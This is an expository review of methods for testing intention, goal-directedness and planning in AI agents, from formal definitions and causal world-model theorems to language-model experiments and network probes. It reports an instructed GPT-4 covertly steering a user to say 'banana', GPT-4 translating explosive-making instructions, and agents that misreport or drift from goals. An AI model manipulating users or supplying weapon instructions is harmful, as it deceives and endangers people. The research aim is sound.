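Much of this comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They used a similar inequality, with a reference set and a smallest set of variables, to define intending to *affect* a variable, and added that the agent intends whichever possible value of that variable is best for the agent. Ward and colleagues object to this last step. Suppose a program recommends videos and gains most when the user falls asleep with the app running, which the program cannot influence. The older definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep, whereas the newer one implies that it intends the viewing that its recommendations bring about.

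The third condition excludes side effects, but it can also exclude a real goal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values both good grades and the job they lead to. In the simplest model, the student does not intend to get the job, because guaranteeing the grades is enough to make studying pointless. The same problem arises with infants who enjoy pulling cloths. Suppose the cloth's movement is itself worth 2 to an infant, so pulling yields 2 + 10 − 1 = 11. Guaranteeing only the toy raises the value of waiting to 10, which is still less than the value of pulling. Guaranteeing the movement also brings the toy, so the value of waiting rises to 12. Guaranteeing the movement alone is therefore enough to make pulling pointless, and the definition implies that the infant does not intend to get the toy.

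Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by giving the student's sense of accomplishment its own variable, and the same solution works for the infant's enjoyment. Guaranteeing the enjoyment alone raises the value of waiting to only 2. Waiting becomes as good as pulling only when both the enjoyment and the toy are guaranteed, so the infant intends both.

The result therefore depends on how the modeller divides up the situation, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. If the model treats the cloth's movement and its rustling as one variable, the agent intends the rustling. The result also depends on the reference set. Suppose the agent could also fetch the toy with a stick, which lowers its utility by 3, and the tester uses this as the only alternative to pulling the cloth. Even if the toy were guaranteed, the agent would still do better with the cloth (9) than with the stick (7), so getting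 the toy doesn't count as intended. This makes sense because wanting the toy explains why the agent pulled instead of waiting, but not why it preferred the cloth to the stick.

### Turning the definition into a test

A tester usually cannot see what an agent believes or how much it values a toy. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and prefers its original policy only when that policy is strictly better. Real agents do not meet these conditions, so a change in behaviour supports a claim of intention but does not prove it.

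An agent acting from a coordinated habit should fail the test, because the sight of a toy on a distant cloth triggers the pull whether or not an adult is about to help. But the toy must still be out of reach on the cloth when the agent learns that it will be given the toy. If the tester hands it over first, the trigger is gone and even a habitual pull stops.

The tester can tell a person this, but has to teach a program a signal for it. The tester could use two rooms, as in the devaluation test for programs. In one, the program learns to pull the cloth while a green lamp is off. In the other, which has no cloth, the toy arrives by itself whenever the green lamp is on. The tester then freezes the program's weights and turns on the green lamp beside the cloth for the first time. If the program pulled the cloth to get the toy and can combine the two lessons, it should wait. To check whether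 any unfamiliar light would stop it from pulling, the tester could use a second lamp that signals only the rustling.

The free toy also has to arrive promptly. If it arrives two steps later than it would after a pull, a discount factor of 0.9 makes it worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. Pulling is worth about 9, so even an agent that wants only the toy should keep pulling.

Without a signal, a frozen program will keep pulling whether or not it does so from habit, and a program that can still learn will eventually stop even if it was pulling from habit.

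The tester might instead train a fresh copy of the program in a room where the toy always comes. This copy would learn to wait, because pulling would only lower its reward by 1. The training method and the program together then satisfy the behavioural definition, but so would almost any habit that an agent learns through reward. Retraining shows that the program learned to pull because of the toy, but not that the trained program pulls in order to get it.

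Ward and colleagues apply their test to CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One program was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the program kept running to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, at least on its own, the program's reason for running there. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was close, which they count as intending to get the coin. This second conclusion is weaker because moving the coin changes what might trigger a habit as well as how easy the coin is to get, and a habit of running to any visible coin would have the same effect.

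They also instructed GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the question already mentioned a banana, it simply agreed, but if the question mentioned an apple, it still hinted. The apple is a good control because it shows that mentioning just any fruit was not enough to stop the hints.

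Another of their examples shows that guaranteeing an outcome can give a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or led GPT-4 to weigh harmlessness more heavily against helpfulness. A tester could check this by naming the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it.

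### What near-perfect adaptation would prove

Passing the guarantee test does not show that an agent knows why the means works. Transfer tests look for that knowledge, but each one excludes only certain simpler rules the agent might be following. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove more generally that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it chooses nearly as well as possible after a large enough range of changes to that environment. If the agent's choices are perfect, the model is exact.

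For example, an agent watches someone else pull a cloth and bets on whether the toy will come. The toy comes 80% of the time, except when an experimenter has pinned it to the table before the pull, so that it can't come. The agent doesn't know whether the toy is pinned, only the probability *q* that it isn't. The toy then comes with probability 0.8 × *q*, which is above 0.5 when *q* is above 0.625, so that is when the agent should bet on the toy. An observer who doesn't know the 80% can calculate it from the value of *q* at which the agent switches its bet, since 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8.

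Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points like this one to reconstruct which variables affect which, and how strongly. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition for the general case. An agent that controls an outcome despite many kinds of disturbance has to take into account the outcome's causes, the causes of those causes, and so on.

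The theorem requires the agent to do well after every *local* change to the environment, meaning one that alters a variable without depending on the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. If a feature is either present or absent, an experimenter can leave it alone, force it to be present, force it to be absent or reverse it. With four options for each, five such features allow 1,024 combinations before any mixing. The transfer test with the cloth and the tray has only four versions, so an agent that passes them all could still be using a rule that fails on a fifth, much as the chimpanzees with the trap-tube may only have learned to push food away from the trap.

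The agent must also adapt without retraining. It may be told what has changed, which makes the task easier, but it doesn't have to be. The best choice must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise one fixed action would always be best. Even then, the theorem has rare exceptions, such as a variable that makes the result less predictable without changing its average. If the agent's choices are only fairly good, the model may also lack weak causal links.

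The 2024 theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's choice does not affect the environment, such as betting or diagnosis. It therefore applies to the agent that bets on the toy but not to one that pulls the cloth. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for agents whose actions do affect the environment.

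### Many goals in the same environment

A related theorem concerns new goals instead of new environments. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can follow instructions to reach a series of subgoals. They show how an observer can recover the probabilities of each action's outcomes by giving the agent pairs of goals and seeing which it chooses.

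Suppose again that a pull brings the toy 80% of the time, and that someone puts the toy back after each attempt. The observer asks the agent to pull ten times and to choose between two targets, getting the toy more than seven times or getting it at most seven times. The first has a probability of about 68%. If the dividing line is eight instead, "at most eight" is the better choice, at about 62%. An agent that chooses well therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when the line moves from seven to eight, and the observer can infer that the true probability is near 0.8.

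The theorem limits the error in each recovered probability *P*:

error ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Here *n* is the largest number of subgoals in a goal, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With *P* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.60 for goals with two subgoals, which is almost uninformative, and about 0.085 for goals with 50. Long goals therefore require even an agent that often fails to have an accurate model. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if it does so perfectly.

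Pulling a cloth to reach a toy takes two steps, but success at this one goal falls far short of the theorem's conditions. The agent must reach the required standard on a whole family of goals, although the proof uses only a small selection of them. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules must not change. The agent must see the whole state and choose without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two requirements and reduces the range of goals the agent must master.

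The theorem's conditions may also be stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents violated the conditions by failing completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

An agent that can reach any goal in one environment may still lack causal understanding. Richens and colleagues point out that it need not know the direction of cause and effect between things that change at the same moment. For example, it can plan perfectly without knowing whether a cloth carries a toy or a hidden thread pulls both, as long as nobody cuts the thread. But if the agent can itself separate the toy from the cloth, a complete model of what its actions lead to will already include some of this knowledge.

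Neither theorem shows that the agent *uses* the model an observer can recover. Richens and colleagues say their result does not establish that the agent plans, or what it knows in any deeper sense. An enormous table that only lists the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could recover the probabilities from it. The theorems therefore show that an agent this capable must have absorbed detailed information about its environment, but they don't rule out that it acts from habit.

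### Is a goal-directed system an agent?

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that engineers are right to call any program trained by reinforcement learning an agent, and that programs trained by supervised learning, which usually learn from labelled examples, are not agents. Both kinds learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, which is enough for agency by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output makes possible. A pull on the cloth changes what the program can do next, and reinforcement learning strengthens the pull for that reason. A program that labels photographs does not affect which photograph comes next.

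By this standard, a program that uses stored action values to choose to pull the cloth is an agent, even though it would fail the guarantee test. Its pull has a purpose because of how the program learned to pull. This fits how people talk about their own habits, since someone who drives home without thinking about the route is still doing something. Critics can reply that the program would pull just as readily if the toy were worthless, so the purpose explains how it learned to pull better than why it pulls now.

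*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that an agent must be able to form counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if it acted in one way or another. This requirement seems to exclude the program with stored values and include one that plans. It also ties agency to the moment of choice, which is when the guarantee test checks for it. But it may exclude some simple animals and young infants, and it is hard to apply to a network whose choices reveal a model that it may never use.

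One compromise is to count the simple learner as a minimal agent but say that only systems that search ahead through a model act for reasons. Some philosophers instead compare systems along several dimensions of agency. Both approaches fit the experimental results better than a yes-or-no classification, because an agent can pass a devaluation test and still fail to adjust when a link in its route changes.

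### Agency, consciousness and moral status

Agency also matters in debates about moral status, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. Moral status is different from moral responsibility, since a newborn baby has moral status but is not responsible for anything. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, asks whether an agent built on reinforcement learning can be responsible for what it does, in the sense that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate.

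Those who give weight to agency argue that a being with goals can do well or badly by its own standards. If someone secretly destroys a novelist's only manuscript and the novelist dies without finding out, many people would say this harmed the novelist without causing suffering. If frustrating a being's aims can harm it without affecting how it feels, then perhaps a being that feels nothing can also be harmed. Agency may also call for respect that has little to do with feelings, such as not interfering with another's choices without good reason.

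Those who think moral status requires consciousness can reply that the novelist could feel, and cared about the book partly because of that. A program that pulls a cloth to earn a reward has a goal that someone could frustrate, but if it has no experiences, it is hard to see who this would be bad for. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* describes sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, as arguably sufficient for moral status and possibly necessary.

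Infants are a good reason not to require sophisticated agency for moral status. A baby's pain matters just as much even though the baby can't yet use a rake to get a toy. It is harder to say whether agency without sentience would be enough, and the novelist's case can't settle this because the novelist had both. Supporters of agency may point out that it is easier to test for than consciousness, but that practical advantage gives no reason to think agency is what matters morally.

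The two may also be connected. Butlin starts from the idea that an experience that feels good or bad represents something as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. If so, evidence that an agent pulls because it wants the toy could help show whether the agent meets one of the conditions for such an experience. It would not show that the agent is conscious, since a system might represent the toy as something to obtain without feeling anything.

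## Testing language-model agents that have read about the tests

Unlike rats, infants and pigeons, a language model has probably read about the kinds of experiments used to test it, because it learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of published text. That text is likely to describe Adams's rats, which kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, and to explain what a goal-directed animal would have done instead. If a model stops pulling the cloth when a tester says the toy on it has become worthless, it may have been pulling to get the toy, or it may have stopped because that is how descriptions of such experiments usually continue.

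Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call this second possibility the extrapolation explanation. They focus on claims that models can be anxious or helpless, but the problem affects any test that psychologists have written about. In one of their examples, GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about an ambush or a car accident, and calmer ones after reading a relaxation text. Published writing describes people responding this way, so a model could produce the same scores without anything resembling anxiety.

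Extrapolation is a serious problem for the claim that a model and a person share a process, but less serious for the claim that a model's pull depends on the value of the toy. If the model stops pulling whenever it reads that the toy is worthless, its action depends on that value, wherever it learned to respond this way. But a model that follows familiar stories may stop in the textbook version of the test and keep pulling in a situation that no published story resembles.

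A language model's success on a test problem can depend on the order in which the options are listed. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, 12 short problems, many of them from famous experiments. It answered six correctly and made human-like mistakes on the others. In one problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the solver has to choose which to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, although most people choose A and 4. When the researchers listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K, again picking A and the last card on the list.

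### Habits in the conversation and habits in the weights

A language model can carry the effects of experience in its weights or in its context, which is the text it is currently reading, including the record of its own actions. Schulz and Scheuber tell the two apart by starting a new conversation with nothing carried over, which removes the effects held in the context but keeps those that training put into the weights. The tester must also remove any notes that the agent wrote for itself and reads at the start of each conversation.

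Like the recurrent network in the two-step task, a language model can learn from reward while its weights stay fixed. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes models whose choices improve as the context fills with their past attempts and the rewards they received.

A model can also start repeating itself after a single attempt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models just after a call to a software tool had failed. When the models had four possible calls to choose from, the probability of making the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that 83% of the effect came from having the wording of the call in the context. This resembles the tendency of Moskovitz's agent to repeat actions just because it has performed them before. It is not a habit in the usual sense,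 because the call had never earned a reward.

Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake. Repetition can therefore come from either the context or the model's weights. Earlier mistakes in a conversation also worsen the performance of larger models. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), GPT-4.1's score on a spatial reasoning task fell from about 46 to 17 after two earlier turns containing errors.

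These results matter even for a devaluation test without feedback, because the record of one pull may make another pull more likely. A tester should begin each trial in a new conversation or score only the first choice.

### Forecasts, told copies and other controls

To find out whether published text already predicts a result, Schulz and Scheuber propose asking other language models to forecast it. The procedure applies when the experimenter changes the agent's behaviour through text in its context:

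1. The tester decides what to measure and how close a forecast must come to count as a match.
2. At least two models from other developers read the same text and predict the result, once for a person and once for a model, under several wordings. If possible, at least one of them should have finished training before the study appeared.
3. The tester asks each forecasting model whether it already knows the study.
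4. The tester runs the experiment repeatedly to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. The tester reports every forecast beside every result, along with the prompts and model versions.

Suppose an agent pulls the cloth in 90% of runs, but in only 20% after reading that the toy is worthless. If the forecasting models predicted a drop of about 70 percentage points, the result cannot distinguish goal-directed action from text continuation. It isn't evidence against goal-directed action either, since a goal-directed agent would also stop pulling. If pulling repeatedly fell only to 85%, the result would be more interesting, because the forecasting models did not predict it from the published text.

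The forecasting models have to come from other developers because a copy of the tested model shares its weights. A correct prediction from the copy may only be the same answer in different words, and a wrong one may only reflect that models are poor at predicting themselves. When Schulz and Scheuber tried their procedure on the anxiety study, three models from other developers, none of which reported familiarity with the study, predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall. They did less well at predicting the score after each individual text.

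If training has changed the weights, there is no text for a forecasting model to read. Schulz and Scheuber's alternative is a told copy, the model as it was before training. It reads the training examples, or a description of the training history, and then takes the test without being trained. If it behaves like the trained model, the tester can't tell the effect of training from the effect of reading about it. If it behaves differently, training had an effect that reading the description did not. The tester must first check on a separate task that the copy can use such a description, because small models often can't.

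Schulz and Scheuber accept that the same material can affect a model differently in its context than in its weights, so a told copy gives weaker evidence than a missed forecast. For tests of habit, the form of the material also matters. A copy that reads a transcript of 500 rewarded pulls may keep pulling because the transcript makes repetition more likely, as in Gumaan's small models. A tester should therefore also use a copy that reads only a short summary.

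Rewording the test, or writing new items, guards against memorized answers. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) replaced the potions and ingredients in a potion-brewing game with invented words such as "daxes" and "blickets". The change had little effect on the models' choices. But psychologists have used these words in published experiments for years, so they are hardly new to a language model. Even with entirely new words, a model might recognize the structure of a test and extrapolate from what it has read about similar ones.

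Identical copies make the best controls, because they differ only in what the tester does to them. Comparing a trained copy with an untrained one shows that training changed something, but not which feature of the training was responsible. To test a particular feature, the control copy should go through the same training with only that feature changed. For example, in the first experiment in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026), pairs of copies of a small model played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A, while the other received the same rewards whatever it chose, much like the infants who watched a replay of the mobile.

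The copies whose choices affected their rewards later learned a new task faster in all eight pairs. But the two copies in each pair had also practised different choices, so in the second experiment Schulz trained both on the same fixed answers with the same number of rewards. Only the link between answer and reward differed, and the copies with the link again learned faster, in all 16 pairs. Schulz cleared the context before the new task, so the difference must have been in the weights. The experiment did not include a told copy, and it measured how fast the models learned later, so it does not show whether they had been answering in order to get the reward.

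### A proposed devaluation experiment

Schulz and Scheuber also propose a devaluation experiment for a language-model agent, which they have not run. The agent would learn from rewards to give certain responses to certain cues, with no text describing habits or goals. One copy would train briefly and an identical copy for much longer. The experimenter would then make one outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. Finally, both copies would receive the cues again without feedback.

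An agent might keep responding for the worthless outcome because it has only a weak record of which response earns which outcome, or because extensive practice has made the pathway from cue to response too strong. Both explanations come from a debate about compulsive behaviour in people. To decide between them, the experimenter would test what the agent knows about the outcomes, then silence the cue-to-response pathway inside the network and repeat the test.

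| Account of why the agent keeps responding | Brief and extended training | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Similar persistence after both | Impaired | The agent still responds for the worthless outcome |
| Excess habit | Persistence only after extended training | Intact | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

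Textbooks describe the excess-habit pattern, so forecasting models may predict it, which would make the first two comparisons less useful. Schulz and Scheuber would not count a match as evidence for an account if the forecasting models had predicted it, though they would still count a mismatch as evidence against the account. They acknowledge that this rule can discard true matches. Silencing avoids the problem because the agent reads the same text before and after, so any change in its response must come from the change to the network.

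However, silencing works only if the habit pathway and the goal-directed pathway are separate enough to identify, and in current language models they rarely are. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with separate controllers for habits and goals, which would make silencing easy. But the designers took the agent's habits from a list of human ones, so silencing them would reveal nothing about habits that an agent had learned.

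If the outcome is made worthless in a silent phase, the test is informative only if the agent encounters the outcome without performing the action that produces it, as Adams's rats did away from the lever. Announcing that the outcome is worthless avoids this problem, but doing so just before the agent can act is close to telling it to stop. Adding a second outcome that keeps its value would show whether the agent stops only the action that produces the worthless one, but not whether it took the announcement as an instruction.

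Extended training may also change a network in ways unrelated to habit. Schulz and Scheuber recommend a control trained for the same number of steps on neutral material. Here, that could be a third copy that trains briefly on the tested responses and then practises unrelated ones until it has trained as long as the second. If the third copy persists as much as the second, practice at the tested response can't explain the persistence.

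### Signs of planning

Schulz and Scheuber cite GPT-3 as evidence that a language model can learn in a goal-directed way. Binz and Schulz had given it a text version of the two-step task, and its choices showed the pattern expected from planning. This evidence is weak because fixed responses to the last outcome produce the same pattern. Binz and Schulz generated the trials with a program, so GPT-3 could not have memorized the answers, but its training data may have described how people behave in the task. GPT-3 also failed a separate test of causal reasoning.

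More recent agents can use a means reliably, but this too can mislead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent on a grid needed a key to open a door between it and the goal, and it succeeded every time. An agent that fetches every key it sees would also have a perfect score, so the researchers added grids with a key that opened nothing. The useless key still influenced where the agent went. They suggest that the agent had learned from text about games that keys are associated with progress. If so, its weights contained something like a habit learned from text instead of from reward.

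A model's planning may also depend on how much it has already written. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning (2026)* estimated planning from two models' internal activity as they generated random samples. The models planned only a short way ahead at first, but their planning became stronger as they wrote more. Scoring only an agent's first choice is the best protection against learning during the test, but if agents are similar to these models, they may make that choice before they have much of a plan.

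### Persisting with a goal

Molinaro and colleagues compared models and people on how long they stay with a goal that is no longer the best. In each round, the player picks one kind of sea animal and tries to fill a net with it. Every turn brings a new offer of crabs, octopuses and fish. Switching to another animal empties the net. The offers sometimes jump so sharply that switching is still worthwhile, but people tend to do it too late.

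The researchers measured this tendency by finding the point at which a player is equally likely to keep or abandon the current goal. The player's score is the advantage of abandoning the goal at that point. An ideal player would score 0. A positive score means staying too long, and a negative score means switching too early.

| Player | Persistence (average) | Nets filled (average) | Best alternative chosen after switching |
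|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur, trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not in the table because it abandoned its first goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, too rarely to calculate a score. Gemini was close to people on all three measures, but Molinaro and colleagues warn that it may have trained on the human data, which were public. Qwen's persistence was also close to people's, but it filled fewer nets, so a similar score on one measure doesn't mean that it played similarly.

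Persistence in this game is not necessarily habit, since a player who keeps filling a net with crabs may be doing so entirely to get crabs. To find out, a tester could announce that crab nets no longer earn points and see whether the player still chooses crabs. A player that did would look more like it was acting from habit, though the usual doubts about announcements would apply.

The potion game provides clearer evidence of repetition without a purpose. Players choose which potion to make and try to find the recipe. GPT-5 chose the same potion again on 99% of trials, but it also got the recipe right on 95%, so it was mostly repeating something that worked. GPT-5.4, which played through a web browser as people do, chose the same potion again on 84% of trials but got the recipe right on only 27%. It tended to choose the same ingredients again whether or not they had worked. Reward can't explain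 repeating a recipe that has never worked, but difficulty using the web page might.

### Tools that stop working

Language-model agents often use software tools, such as search engines, as means to an end. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested what seven agents do when a search tool keeps returning irrelevant text. Each agent could take up to eight actions to answer a question. The researchers asked the agent whether the latest result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation that the agent never saw again. The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions.

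Continuing could be reasonable if the agents expected the next search to work. Zhang and colleagues therefore also asked them to estimate their chances if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, so its searches may have been goal-directed but based on a false belief. A false belief of this kind doesn't explain the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, which answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

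The original instructions did not say that searches were limited or that giving no answer counted as wrong. When the researchers added this information, the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. Raising the limit from eight actions to 16 made them wait longer. The agents timed their answers more by the deadline than by their own judgement that the tool had failed.

This resembles the excess-habit pattern, in which the agent knows the outcome but this knowledge has little effect on its action. But nobody varied how much practice the agents had with search tools, so the cause could be something other than habit. *Inherited Goal Drift (2026)* reports a similar gap. After their goal was changed, most models correctly named the new one but did not keep to it. In both cases, asking a model what it knew would have misled the tester about what it would do.

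In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of equivalent scheduling tools, only one of which worked at any time. The working group changed without warning, and a failed call returned only a notice of failure. After 40 turns, Ye split each session into three versions. One kept the same working group, one returned to an earlier group, and one switched to a group that had never worked before. The table gives the share of turns on which each agent completed the task.

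| Agent | No change | Return to an earlier group | Switch to a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

The version without a change is a control, because it shows how often the agents would have failed anyway. But completing the task after a change doesn't show that an agent has adapted. In the version without a change, MiMo directed only 40% of its calls to the working group, so it may have succeeded after the return to the earlier group because it had never stopped using that group. GPT-5.5 did well with the new group even though only 25% of its calls went to it, because GPT-5.5 often called several groups at once.

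Some routines also began without reward. DeepSeek tended to choose one group early and stay with it even when it didn't work. Repeated failure should have weakened a habit built by reward, so this persistence looks more like the repetition that Gumaan found.

Ye also told the agents to reuse the last tool that worked and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek improved greatly, which shows that instructions could override their routines, but the other two agents hardly improved. The gains don't show planning, because the instruction itself prescribes a fixed response to the last outcome. A similar problem arises in fixing software. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling (2026)* compared four kinds of assistance across 1,350 attempts and found that changes in how agents used tools did not bring comparable gains in the number of bugs fixed.

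Ye's test also resembles the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a well-known psychological test in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Ye searched the agents' written reasoning for signs that they recognized an experiment. References to a test, benchmark or experiment appeared in none of DeepSeek's 35,095 passages and in 37 of MiMo's 44,240. This makes deliberate play-acting less likely, but a model can continue a familiar pattern without writing down where it comes from.

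## Looking inside the network when behaviour does not decide

An agent's choices and written reasoning may not show why it acted as it did. Suppose two programs respond correctly in all four versions of the transfer test with the cloth and the tray. One works out whether the toy rests on the support, while the other has stored a response to each picture.

Failure is also ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that an agent may miss a goal because it lacks the ability, or because it acts sensibly on a mistaken picture of its surroundings.

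An artificial network's activity offers another source of evidence. This activity is the long list of numbers the network computes between receiving an input and selecting an action. A tester can record these numbers, and can also change some of them and let the network continue.

### Reading the activity and changing it

A probe is a small separate program that a researcher trains to predict some fact from a network's activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer a score,

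score = weight 1 × activity 1 + weight 2 × activity 2 + …,

and picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe does well in new situations, the network's activity contains the information. It does not follow that the network uses it.

Suppose a network's activity includes two numbers. The first is 1 when the toy is worth having and 0 when it isn't, and the second is 1 when a cloth is in view and 0 otherwise. If the network pulls whenever the second number is above 0.5, changing the first from 1 to 0 will not stop the pull. If it pulls only when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5, the same change will stop it. A probe can read the first number perfectly in both networks, so only the intervention shows which network uses that number to decide whether to pull.

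A powerful enough probe may also itself solve the task from raw information that the network merely passes along. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on an untrained network, or on the original input, and see how much worse it does.

### A chess network that looks ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applies both methods to the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a search program, but the researchers studied the network alone. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a smaller version did not, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them.

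For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They then used activation patching: they gave the network the original puzzle but replaced its activity for one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered position. The square where the player's *following* move would land was unusually important. Patching it in one of the later layers reduced the odds of the correct immediate move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

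The researchers also found a connection that carries information from that square to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single number to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

This is good evidence of looking ahead, at least in positions that the researchers selected because they seemed to require it. The researchers did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it does, and that it can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. However, the network learned by imitating the results of a search program, so it had a planner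 to copy even though nobody built one into it.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, provides a cleaner case. Boxes cannot be pulled back, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from reward alone, with no search program to imitate and no built-in model of the game. Networks of this design solve more levels when they have extra time before moving, which looks like planning but might have other causes, just as fixed responses can produce the signature of planning in the two-step task.

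Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and whether the agent would later step onto it and from where. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the routes became more accurate, although nothing on the board had changed. In some levels, the network seemed to start with an obvious route and replace it when it proved blocked.

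To test whether the agent depended on these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

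| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way: probe's patterns | Agent walks the long way: random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way: probe's patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random patterns of similar strength also worked about a third of the time in most cases, so just disturbing the network can stop the agent from taking the short route. The probe's patterns worked much more often, and the agent still had to complete a different solution, which a damaged network would be unlikely to do. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. The researchers also repeated the "never" pattern at every step, so the agent didn't have to maintain the altered plan on its own.

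Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plans of a network of the same type without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In many channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. The researchers classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

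Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. This worked in 86% of cases with the channels for box movements and 53% with those for the agent's own movements, compared with 83% and 21% for the patterns from earlier probes. They conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation, not a causal one, because the probes also relied on channels that only happened to vary with the plan. The figures support this for the agent's movements, but the difference for boxes is small. Changing channels that hold only the next action worked almost every time, but this is little evidence of planning because a network acting from habit would need such channels too.

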